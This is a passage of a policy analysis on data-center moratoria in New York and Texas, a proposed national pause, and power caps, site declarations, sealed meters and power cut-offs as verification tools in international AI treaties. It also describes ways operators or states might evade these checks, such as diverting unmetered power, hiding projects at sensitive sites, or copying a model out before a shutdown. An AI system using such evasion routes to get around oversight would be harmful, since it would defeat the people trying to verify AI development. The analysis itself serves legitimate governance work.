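Projects that need only local permits or routine state approvals can continue. Other projects can go ahead if DEC had judged their applications complete before July 14. DLA Piper notes in *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) that the order has no separate exemption for projects already under construction. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, think that renewals of existing permits fall outside the pause, but advise builders to check with DEC.

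DEC may also require any applicant to state in writing whether its project relates to a data center. This makes it harder for a developer to present a power plant or a water intake as a separate project.

Developers can't avoid the order by generating power on site, because the threshold depends on how much power a site can consume, not where it comes from. On-site generation may even make the pause harder to avoid, since a large gas plant usually needs an air permit from DEC, while a data center on grid power might need fewer state permits.

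The pause ends when another agency, the Department of Public Service, completes a study of data centers' environmental effects, but it is unclear when that will be. Although the governor's press release gave a one-year limit, Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) found no deadline in the order itself. Kosek and Lee say the study is due within 12 months, though they also call the one-year figure a target. A court could end the pause sooner. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026) says it is unsettled how far a governor can suspend permit processing by executive action.

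### The legislature's bill

On June 4, six weeks before the order, the legislature passed a stricter moratorium, the *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (New York State Assembly, 2026). The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

| | Executive order | Bill |
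|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 50 MW that a site consumes or can consume | 20 MW of peak demand |
| What stops | Discretionary DEC permits | All new DEC permits and approvals |
| Duration | Until the state completes its study | One year from the date the law takes effect |
| Projects under way | Exempt if DEC had judged the application complete | Exempt if construction has begun |
| Permit renewals | Not addressed | Exempt |

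The bill covers any data center that receives electricity, gas or water from a utility, or has asked to. A site that burned utility gas in its own turbines would be covered even without a grid connection. This is a useful model for a power cap because few large sites could operate with none of these services.

The lower threshold would probably affect little of the power developers have requested. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* counts 28 large data centers in the state's connection queue with a combined 9,682 MW, an average of 346 MW. The lower threshold matters more for developers who might shrink a project to avoid the pause, though a site just under 20 MW could still complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 100 days.

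The bill also has permanent rules, some of which apply to existing sites. Starting in 2030, data centers of 5 MW or more would have to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources, rising to two-thirds in 2035 and 90% in 2040. Utilities would have to put large data centers in a separate rate class that pays all the costs of serving them.

DEC would have up to 18 months to publish a report on data centers, including their number, locations, and average and peak loads. A regulator enforcing a power cap would need much of the same information. But the moratorium would end after 12 months, so DEC could resume issuing permits before finishing the report, whereas the executive order requires the study to come first.

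Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill by December 2, when it had not yet reached her desk (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). It was one of more than 750 bills the legislature had passed that session (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). By September 21, the governor had announced new transparency, safety and incident-reporting requirements for data-center developers and operators (Hallum, 2026, *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*).

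The bill fails if Hochul leaves it unsigned for 30 days after receiving it (Mintz, 2026). If she signs it in December, its moratorium will last until December 2027, five months beyond the one-year target for her own order. Any project that starts construction before she signs would be exempt from the bill's moratorium, so the delay gives developers of sites between 20 and 50 MW time to start building.

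### Texas stops its queue

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates most of the state's grid. It used to study each large connection request separately, but a new project could invalidate earlier projects' studies, which ERCOT then had to repeat. In *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026), ERCOT announced that it would study requests above 75 MW in groups, starting with "Batch Zero" in July.

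On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility commission to audit every data center in the connection process. Until they finish, no more data centers can advance, and the state must refuse a connection to any project that fails to comply. Abbott explained in his letter that some data centers had not complied with a state survey of their power and water use (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026).

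Texas can put strong pressure on developers to disclose information by threatening to refuse them a grid connection, but only while they are waiting for one. The threat is much weaker against a site that is already connected, or one that runs on its own gas turbines and never applies.

ERCOT announced the same day that it would delay Batch Zero, in which it had been due to classify the projects by August 7. Utility Dive (2026) reported that ERCOT was aiming to file its audit report on December 10 and did not yet know how the delay would affect the studies. Octus describes two reports planned for that date, one covering which projects qualify for Batch Zero and the other covering the wider effects of data centers. If ERCOT keeps to this schedule, the pause will last a little over four months.

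Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that Batch Zero had about 300 projects, 90% of them data centers. The article also said that no large data centers would come online in Texas until after the November elections. That could be true only of projects still waiting for a connection, because Stargate Abilene, which already had one, doubled its running capacity between late July and November 1.

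### Why 474 GW of requests is not a forecast

When Abbott ordered the audit, ERCOT had requests for about 474 GW of new connections, more than five times its grid's record demand. Data centers accounted for about 90% of the total, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects*. The total had grown since April by 64 GW, nearly three times the average power draw of all American data centers in 2024.

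Developers couldn't soon build all the data centers that have requested power in Texas, even if the state approved them. At a PUE of 1.4, the 427 GW requested would provide about 305 GW of IT power. Memory production can support 25 GW of AI servers a year worldwide, so if all the projects were for AI, equipping them would take the world's entire supply for about 12 years.

Developers request more capacity than they are likely to build. A developer can ask for connections in three places and build in whichever gets power first, so one 500 MW project appears in the queues as 1,500 MW. Some applicants have no customer, financing or chips yet and want to sell their place in the queue to a company that has them. Others ask for the largest capacity they might ever need. Long waits make this worse by encouraging developers to apply early.

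Requests can also understate future capacity because they leave out off-grid sites and computing added at sites that already have power.

#### Making developers pay for their place

Utilities can discourage speculative requests with a large-load tariff, a set of prices and contract terms for very large customers. It may require a deposit, a minimum monthly payment or a fee for withdrawing. Suppose a developer expects a profit *V* if its project goes ahead, loses a deposit *F* if it doesn't, and puts the probability of success at *p*. A request is worth making only if

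*p × V > (1 − p) × F*

If applying is free, even a project with a 1% chance of success is worth a request. If developers must put down a deposit equal to a tenth of the expected profit, the chance has to be above 9%, and with a deposit of a quarter, above 20%. The deposit reduces what serious developers build only if they can't raise the money.

Texas provides some evidence of what such conditions do. Batch Zero has financial and technical requirements, and developers had to post financial security by July 15 (Haubert 2026, *ERCOT Large Load*). Utility Dive reported that at Oncor, a large Texas utility, about 44 GW of the nearly 300 GW pipeline (about 15%) qualified.

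The other 85% was not necessarily speculative. Some projects may have missed a deadline or failed a technical requirement, and they can apply for a later batch. The audit could still disqualify some of the projects that passed, so the 44 GW is not a forecast.

In June the energy-data company Enverus expected Batch Zero to include 55 projects totaling 21.7 GW across Texas, according to Haubert. Oncor's share alone turned out to be twice that.

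A power cap would have the same problem. If a government based each company's allowance on its pending requests, the companies that had requested the most power would get the largest allowances, whether or not they could build the data centers. Capacity that is already running, or under construction with equipment on order, would be a better basis.

### Cities, counties and other states

Local governments acted before the states did. By July 2026 they had adopted more than 100 moratoria across the country, including a two-year moratorium in a Maryland county, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026).

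The number of moratoria is a poor measure of how much capacity they stop. A moratorium in a rural county where nobody has proposed a data center counts the same as one in a county with several gigawatts of projects. A developer may also be able to move to the next county and keep the same utility, customers and construction company.

Lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills by mid-July, according to *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026). Only the bills in Maine and New York had passed the legislature. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed an 18-month moratorium in April (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*).

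### The proposed national moratorium

In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced S. 4214, a bill to pause data-center construction nationwide. Representative Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a federal moratorium in June. Long and Webb reported in July that the idea had not yet won broad support among congressional Democrats.

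Sanders wants to slow construction partly because of AI safety. He told Politico that the country needed time to understand AI's effects on the economy, privacy and children's mental health, "and existential threats as well". His proposal is therefore closer in purpose to a power cap than New York's order or Texas's audit is. But a pause on construction alone would still let companies put more efficient chips into existing buildings.

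### Reasons for and against a pause

Supporters most often argue that new lines, substations and power plants for data centers can raise everyone's electricity bills, and that a utility may be unable to recover the cost if a project fails. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that the order's stated aim is to keep ordinary New Yorkers from paying for these upgrades. Supporters also worry about water, noise and air pollution, and want the state to study these effects before it permits more sites.

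The New York Senate also says in its press release that data centers account for 4% of national energy demand and that this share will triple in the next three years. Smith and colleagues estimate slower growth, with consumption more than tripling over six years.

Opponents say that a pause costs jobs and tax revenue. WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports criticism that New York's order will drive investment out of the state. In Congress, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued that a blanket moratorium would hand leadership in AI to China. Many Republicans prefer the voluntary pledges that technology companies signed with the White House in March, under which the companies buy or build their own power supply. These pledges could protect other customers from higher bills without limiting how much the companies build.

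Lost investment and falling behind China are separate objections to a pause. If a project moves from New York to Ohio, New York loses the jobs but the United States keeps the computing capacity. The country falls behind China only if the project is never built, is built much later or goes abroad. The objection about China is therefore much stronger against a national moratorium than against a pause in one state.

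A state pause that only moves data centers elsewhere does nothing for people who want to slow AI, even if it protects the state's electricity customers.

### What has changed so far

The observed effects are mostly paperwork delays. New York has put incomplete applications for large sites on hold. In Texas, ERCOT missed its August deadline, and hundreds of projects are waiting for the audit. Lower electricity bills, lost jobs, a weaker position against China and a wave of similar laws in other states are still predictions.

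A four-month pause in Texas may delay a data center by less than four months. If the developer is still waiting for a transformer, the connection study can finish late without holding up the project. The pause matters most for projects that have everything except permission to connect.

Researchers would have to follow individual projects to find out whether the pauses reduced national AI capacity or moved it. For each project waiting when a pause began, they would need to know whether the company later built it and, if so, where, how large and how late. They couldn't rely on names alone, because a developer can cancel a site in one state and build a similar one elsewhere through a different subsidiary.

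They would also need totals for operating capacity. Suppose forecasters expected Texas to add 4 GW in 2027 and all other states to add 8 GW, but Texas adds only 3 GW. If the other states add 9 GW, the missing gigawatt probably moved there, but if they add 8 GW, the pause probably reduced the national total. Forecasts are often wrong by more than a gigawatt, so project records would have to support the conclusion.

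Chip deliveries would also help show whether chips or suitable powered buildings are scarcer. If chips are scarcer, a company with a delayed site in Texas will install its chips elsewhere in the country, and national computing capacity will hardly change. If buildings are scarcer, the chips will stay in storage or go abroad.

New York's cutoff date allows a more direct comparison. Projects whose applications DEC judged complete just before July 14 may be similar to those that just missed the date, so later differences between the two groups could show the effect of the pause. But the state has few large projects, and better-prepared developers may have hurried to finish their applications after the legislature passed its bill in June. A cluster of new proposals just under 50 MW would be easier to interpret, because it would suggest that developers were shrinking projects to avoid the order.

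Gigawatt sites take at least a year to build, so much of any effect the pauses have on operating capacity would not appear until 2027 or later.

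## What a power cap could do in an international agreement

Most proposals for an international agreement on AI would limit computation or chips and measure electricity only to help check compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them in July 2026. Four set numerical limits, all in FLOP, FLOP/s or numbers of chips. Five of the eight would monitor power consumption to find hidden sites, and some would also measure power at known sites to help check what the chips are doing.

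### What the existing proposals limit

The fullest draft agreement is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. The other three proposals with numbers are the campaign group ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, and a 2025 paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

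| Proposal | Training ban above | Speed limit | Licensing or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | – | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP or 16 H100-equivalents |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s |

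The numbers are far from settled. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) starts its moratorium at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a thousand times lower than the threshold in *A Narrow Path*, whose lead author is also Miotti.

Of these proposals, the speed limits are the most similar to a power cap. Running at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s with Colossus 2's chips and 8-bit arithmetic takes about 4 MW of IT power, and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s takes about 43 MW. Sixteen H100-equivalents draw about 14 kW, a tenth of what one NVL72 rack draws. A power cap in the hundreds of megawatts would therefore be much looser than any of these proposals.

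At least one proposal, the 2026 blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, would limit power directly. It suggests that the United States and China negotiate how many gigawatts of additional data centers each may build. It argues that self-improving AI systems would need massive new capacity, so even a coarse limit would cause a significant delay. That is plausible for anything that depends on scale, since computing at the largest sites would grow much more slowly without new power. But operators could still install better chips at existing sites, and the limit would not restrict improvements in algorithms.

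The Sanders bill, the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would also set its threshold in megawatts. It would halt construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. Oladimeji's *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders unveil AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reports that it covers AI sites above 20 MW. The bill would also restrict exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without similar safeguards, according to w.media's *Bernie, AOC propose AI data center moratorium bill* (2026), which would give other governments a reason to adopt them. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

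People who want to stop superintelligence disagree about whether one country should go first. *Keep the Future Human* proposes that the United States pause the largest training runs and warn other countries that it may resume them if they refuse to follow. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation*, written for ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour call an American ban on new data centers "unilateral disarmament". They want an agreement whose limits take effect only once enough countries have joined. Their suggested penalties include export controls on countries that build data centers above a certain level, and that level could be set in megawatts.

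An international agreement could limit data-center capacity in megawatts, require countries to declare sites above a set capacity, or provide for stopping a site by cutting off its power.

### A ceiling on capacity

Arms control has often limited something that inspectors could measure, even when it was only loosely related to the danger. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by displacement, and Scher and colleagues note that the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large ships to comply. A clause that limited megawatts in the same way might read:

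> Each Party shall keep the total rated IT power of AI data centers on its territory, and of those its companies control in states outside this agreement, at or below the figure in Annex A. A hall counts at its full rating, even if it is empty, unless inspectors confirm that it holds only non-AI computers. The Parties shall revise Annex A every year.

Inspectors would work out each hall's rating from its cooling and power equipment, then compare the site's total with the capacities printed on its transformers and generators. They would also check utility records, because a site that regularly draws more power than its declared rating allows has understated that rating.

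A new chip generation is the hardest test for this clause. Suppose a party at a 5 GW ceiling replaces chips like those at Colossus 2 with ones that do twice as much computing per megawatt. Its computing capacity doubles from 5.9 million to 11.8 million H100-equivalents without breaching the ceiling. The annual revision could lower the ceiling, but operators would have to switch off equipment they had just bought, and their governments would probably resist. Scher and colleagues' treaty lets the head of its technical body change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. A power cap would need a similar emergency procedure.

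An off-grid campus counts like any other, because the clause covers the power capacity of the data halls, regardless of where the power comes from. The only difference for inspectors is that an off-grid campus has no utility records to check.

Under an equal power cap, a country with less efficient chips would have less compute than its rival. With chips like Horinger's, it would need 12.3 GW to match a rival's 5 GW. But if the agreement allowed it that much and it later imported or developed chips like those at Colossus 2, it would have 14.5 million H100-equivalents, two and a half times as many as its rival. The extra allowance would have to shrink as the country's chips improved, and inspectors could apply that rule only if they knew which chips it had.

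Negotiators would also have trouble using forecasts to set the figure in Annex A. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that the United States alone would need at least 50 GW for AI by 2028. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) adds up publicly disclosed plans and gets 48.5 GW for the whole world by 2030. A ceiling of 40 GW would severely restrict the United States if Anthropic is right, but might not restrict it at all if the global estimate is right.

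The agreement also needs a rule on chips, or a party could stockpile them while staying under its power cap. The MIRI draft lets its council limit the world's annual production of AI chips to what countries need for replacing old ones and for modest growth.

### A size above which a site must be declared

A declaration rule determines which sites inspectors can enter. It doesn't limit how much power anyone uses, so its threshold can be much lower than a ceiling on power use.

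> Before construction begins, each Party shall declare any computing site whose grid connection, generators and batteries can together supply more than 10 MW. It shall admit inspectors within 72 hours of a request and let them meter every power source at the site.

The clause uses the total supply because outsiders can estimate it from the equipment around the building. The clause also covers an off-grid campus, whose generators alone would put it over the threshold.

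The weakness of a 10 MW threshold is how much a site below it can do. With a PUE of 1.4, a site just under 10 MW has about 7 MW of IT power. Using Colossus 2's chips, it could reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in two days and complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 200. Chips twice as efficient would halve both times. Lowering the threshold to match the MIRI draft's 16 H100-equivalents would mean declaring sites of about 20 kW, and many ordinary businesses draw more than that, so an agreement that strict has to count chips. A threshold in megawatts is more useful for an agreement concerned with runs of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP or more, which would take an undeclared site over five years.

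Countries with less efficient chips would have to declare sites with less computing power. A site just under the threshold could hold about 3,400 H100-equivalents with Horinger's chips, compared with 8,400 with Colossus 2's. This unfairness is minor, since a declaration does a country little harm unless it has something to hide.

Some countries have things to hide for reasons unrelated to AI. Scher and Thiergart object that a rule for all sites above about 5 MW would include the computers that run a government's classified networks. Inspectors would also visit hundreds or thousands of sites and find no AI chips at most of them. The later MIRI draft partly addresses this by varying the checks, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. The draft acknowledges that other parties might find this unfair. A government could also hide a secret AI project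 at a sensitive site.

#### Sealed meters

Readings from a meter that the operator controls would be poor evidence. Inspectors would have to choose, install and seal the meters, with one on each grid line, generator and battery, and another on the feed to each hall. Each meter would sign its readings with a secret key, so that anyone could detect a later change. A tamper-evident seal would cover both the casing and the sensors around the cables. The inspectors would then trace the wiring to check that no cable bypasses the meters.

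Nuclear inspectors already work this way on a large scale. The IAEA uses over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, according to figures cited by Scher and colleagues.

Metering both the supplies and the halls lets inspectors check one set of readings against the other. Suppose the supplies to a campus the size of Stargate Abilene average 900 MW over a week, and the hall meters add up to 630 MW. The ratio of supply to hall power is 1.43, which matches what the campus needs for cooling and losses at its peak. If the halls add up to only 560 MW, they account for about 800 MW of supply at that ratio, and roughly 100 MW is going somewhere without a meter.

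A smaller diversion could pass as normal variation. If the ratio moves between 1.35 and 1.43 with the weather, the overhead on 630 MW changes by 50 MW, over three times the power needed for a 100-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. With separate meters on the cooling equipment, inspectors could account for most of that variation, which would leave less room to hide a load.

Meters can also help check what the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a system in which the operator declares its workloads and a small, jointly trusted cluster reruns samples of them. Inspectors compare the total computing declared with the amount they estimate from the power readings. Engineers could add the sensors to existing data centers, but some technical problems remain unsolved, such as predicting how much power an efficient version of each workload should take.

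### Stopping a site by cutting its power

Inspectors who can't tell what a site is doing can still make sure that its chips are off. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement requires chips to be off wherever the available methods can't give enough assurance, and inspectors must keep confirming that they are. Koopmanschap and Barten call complete shutdown reliable even in the worst case, because all of a facility's chips depend on a power supply that the operator can cut from a single point.

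The better place to cut the power is between the batteries and the servers, where a set of switches can stop the AI halls and leave the cooling, the lights and any ordinary halls running. If someone opens only the main breaker at the substation, the batteries and backup generators will keep the servers running. Stopping only the AI chips is easier if they have their own halls, which the MIRI draft also recommends.

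> Within 24 hours of a finding that inspectors cannot verify a site's compliance, the host Party shall disconnect the site's AI halls from every source of power. Inspectors shall seal the switches and meter the feeds until the Parties agree to a restart. The host Party has no vote on the finding or the restart.

Compliance with this clause is easier to check than compliance with the other two. The hall meters should read zero and the seals should be intact. Large sites also have a distinctive heat signature, so other countries could check from above whether it has disappeared.

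The clause doesn't depend on chip efficiency, so it treats a country with Huawei's chips like one with Nvidia's. A new generation of chips matters only because a site could keep computing during the 24 hours before its power goes off. In that time, a 1 GW site with Colossus 2's chips could perform 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 70 times the MIRI draft's limit, and better chips would do more. Inspectors could ask for an immediate stop, but suddenly losing a gigawatt of demand can disturb the grid, so the site would need some time to reduce its load. The developer could also copy a trained model to another site before the power went off.

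An off-grid campus has no utility that a government could order to cut the power. The government would have to order the operator to shut off its own supply, or close the gas pipeline. A site running on solar panels and batteries has no pipeline either, so officials would have to go there to cut the power.

A more serious problem is that a cut-off depends on the host government obeying the order. It works well against a company that defies its own government, but hardly at all against a government that has decided to break the treaty. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could apparently block an order against its own site. The clause above takes away the host's vote for this reason, but those two countries, whose participation matters most, may refuse to sign it. If a party kept violating the treaty, the others could only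 impose sanctions or disable the site by force, which Scher and colleagues note is easier when the chips are in a few known places.

#### Who holds the switch

*A Narrow Path* relies on the cloud company or the AI developer to shut down a model in an emergency. A LessWrong commenter on its announcement worried that they would hesitate because a shutdown would cost them a lot of money, and suggested giving the switch to a regulator that the companies could sue for damages if it acted needlessly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses more on the risk of abuse, and recommends that several parties approve any enforcement action. Both concerns are reasonable, but safeguards against abuse could also delay a necessary shutdown. One compromise is to let a single national regulator stop a site for a few days and require other parties' approval for anything longer.

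A switch in the chips would be more precise than an electrical switch. *Keep the Future Human* proposes chips that need a fresh license after a set amount of computing, so that a governor could stop one model by withholding its license and leave others running. Scher and colleagues expect that hardware secure enough to resist a state would take two to five years to develop, whereas electrical switches work on the chips companies already have.

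### Objections to an international limit

How much an agreement affects ordinary computing depends on which clause a government signs. A declaration rule would require little more than paperwork from a bank or a hospital, and a cut-off would affect only the AI halls if the wiring allows them to be disconnected separately. A ceiling, even one that exempts halls without AI chips, would restrict companies that use AI for search, medicine or engineering but don't build frontier models. A ceiling high enough for those uses would also leave plenty of power for training.

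Governments may also refuse to let a treaty decide how they use their own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten left sovereignty out of their analysis but warn that such frictions may stop an agreement before any technical limit does. The clauses above don't restrict how many power plants a country builds or what its factories use. The foreign meters would be at data centers, and the host country would keep control of the switches. The cap is therefore less intrusive than it sounds, but a country with cheap power and few other industries could still reasonably see it as a limit on its economic development.

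That complaint is stronger because AI capacity is so concentrated. According to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, three countries have 81% of it and the ten largest markets have 93%. If governments froze 48.5 GW in those proportions, all the countries outside the top ten would share about 3.4 GW, less than three times the IT power of Colossus 2. Negotiators could reserve a larger share for latecomers, but only if the leading countries gave up capacity or let the total grow. Negotiators could instead offer access to chips. Under the MIRI draft, members can buy AI chips for monitored sites, while sales to non-members are presumed forbidden. A small country might get more computing by joining than by staying out, but it would still depend on the countries that sell the chips.

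A power cap would also encourage companies to look for ways around it through research. Leahy and Alfour expect companies that can't build data centers to put the money into algorithms. They cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that training a model equivalent to GPT-2 once cost about $43,000 and now costs about $73. Cheaper computing accounts for some of that drop, but it still suggests that a fixed cap could quickly become less effective. Companies already have strong reasons to do this research, and a cap would add to them. But a cap would also slow the research by limiting experiments, so the net effect is hard to predict.

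Scher and colleagues would ban the research, including the design of more efficient AI chips and of training methods that need much less computing. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so governments could monitor them through interviews and whistleblowers. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. A power cap that needed such a ban would be much less appealing, because inspectors would have to monitor researchers as well as power supplies.

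The last objection is that some of the data inspectors would need is sensitive. Maps of substations, feeders and backup supplies would help anyone planning sabotage, and a rival could use power readings taken several times a second to work out when a company was training a model. Scher and colleagues consider electricity data less sensitive than most intelligence and easier to share. That seems right for a site's monthly total but not for its wiring diagram. Inspectors could study the wiring on site without taking copies, and the sealed meters could store the detailed readings and send out only totals and alarms. To trust that the meters sent nothing else, the host would need its own engineers to examine them before they were sealed.
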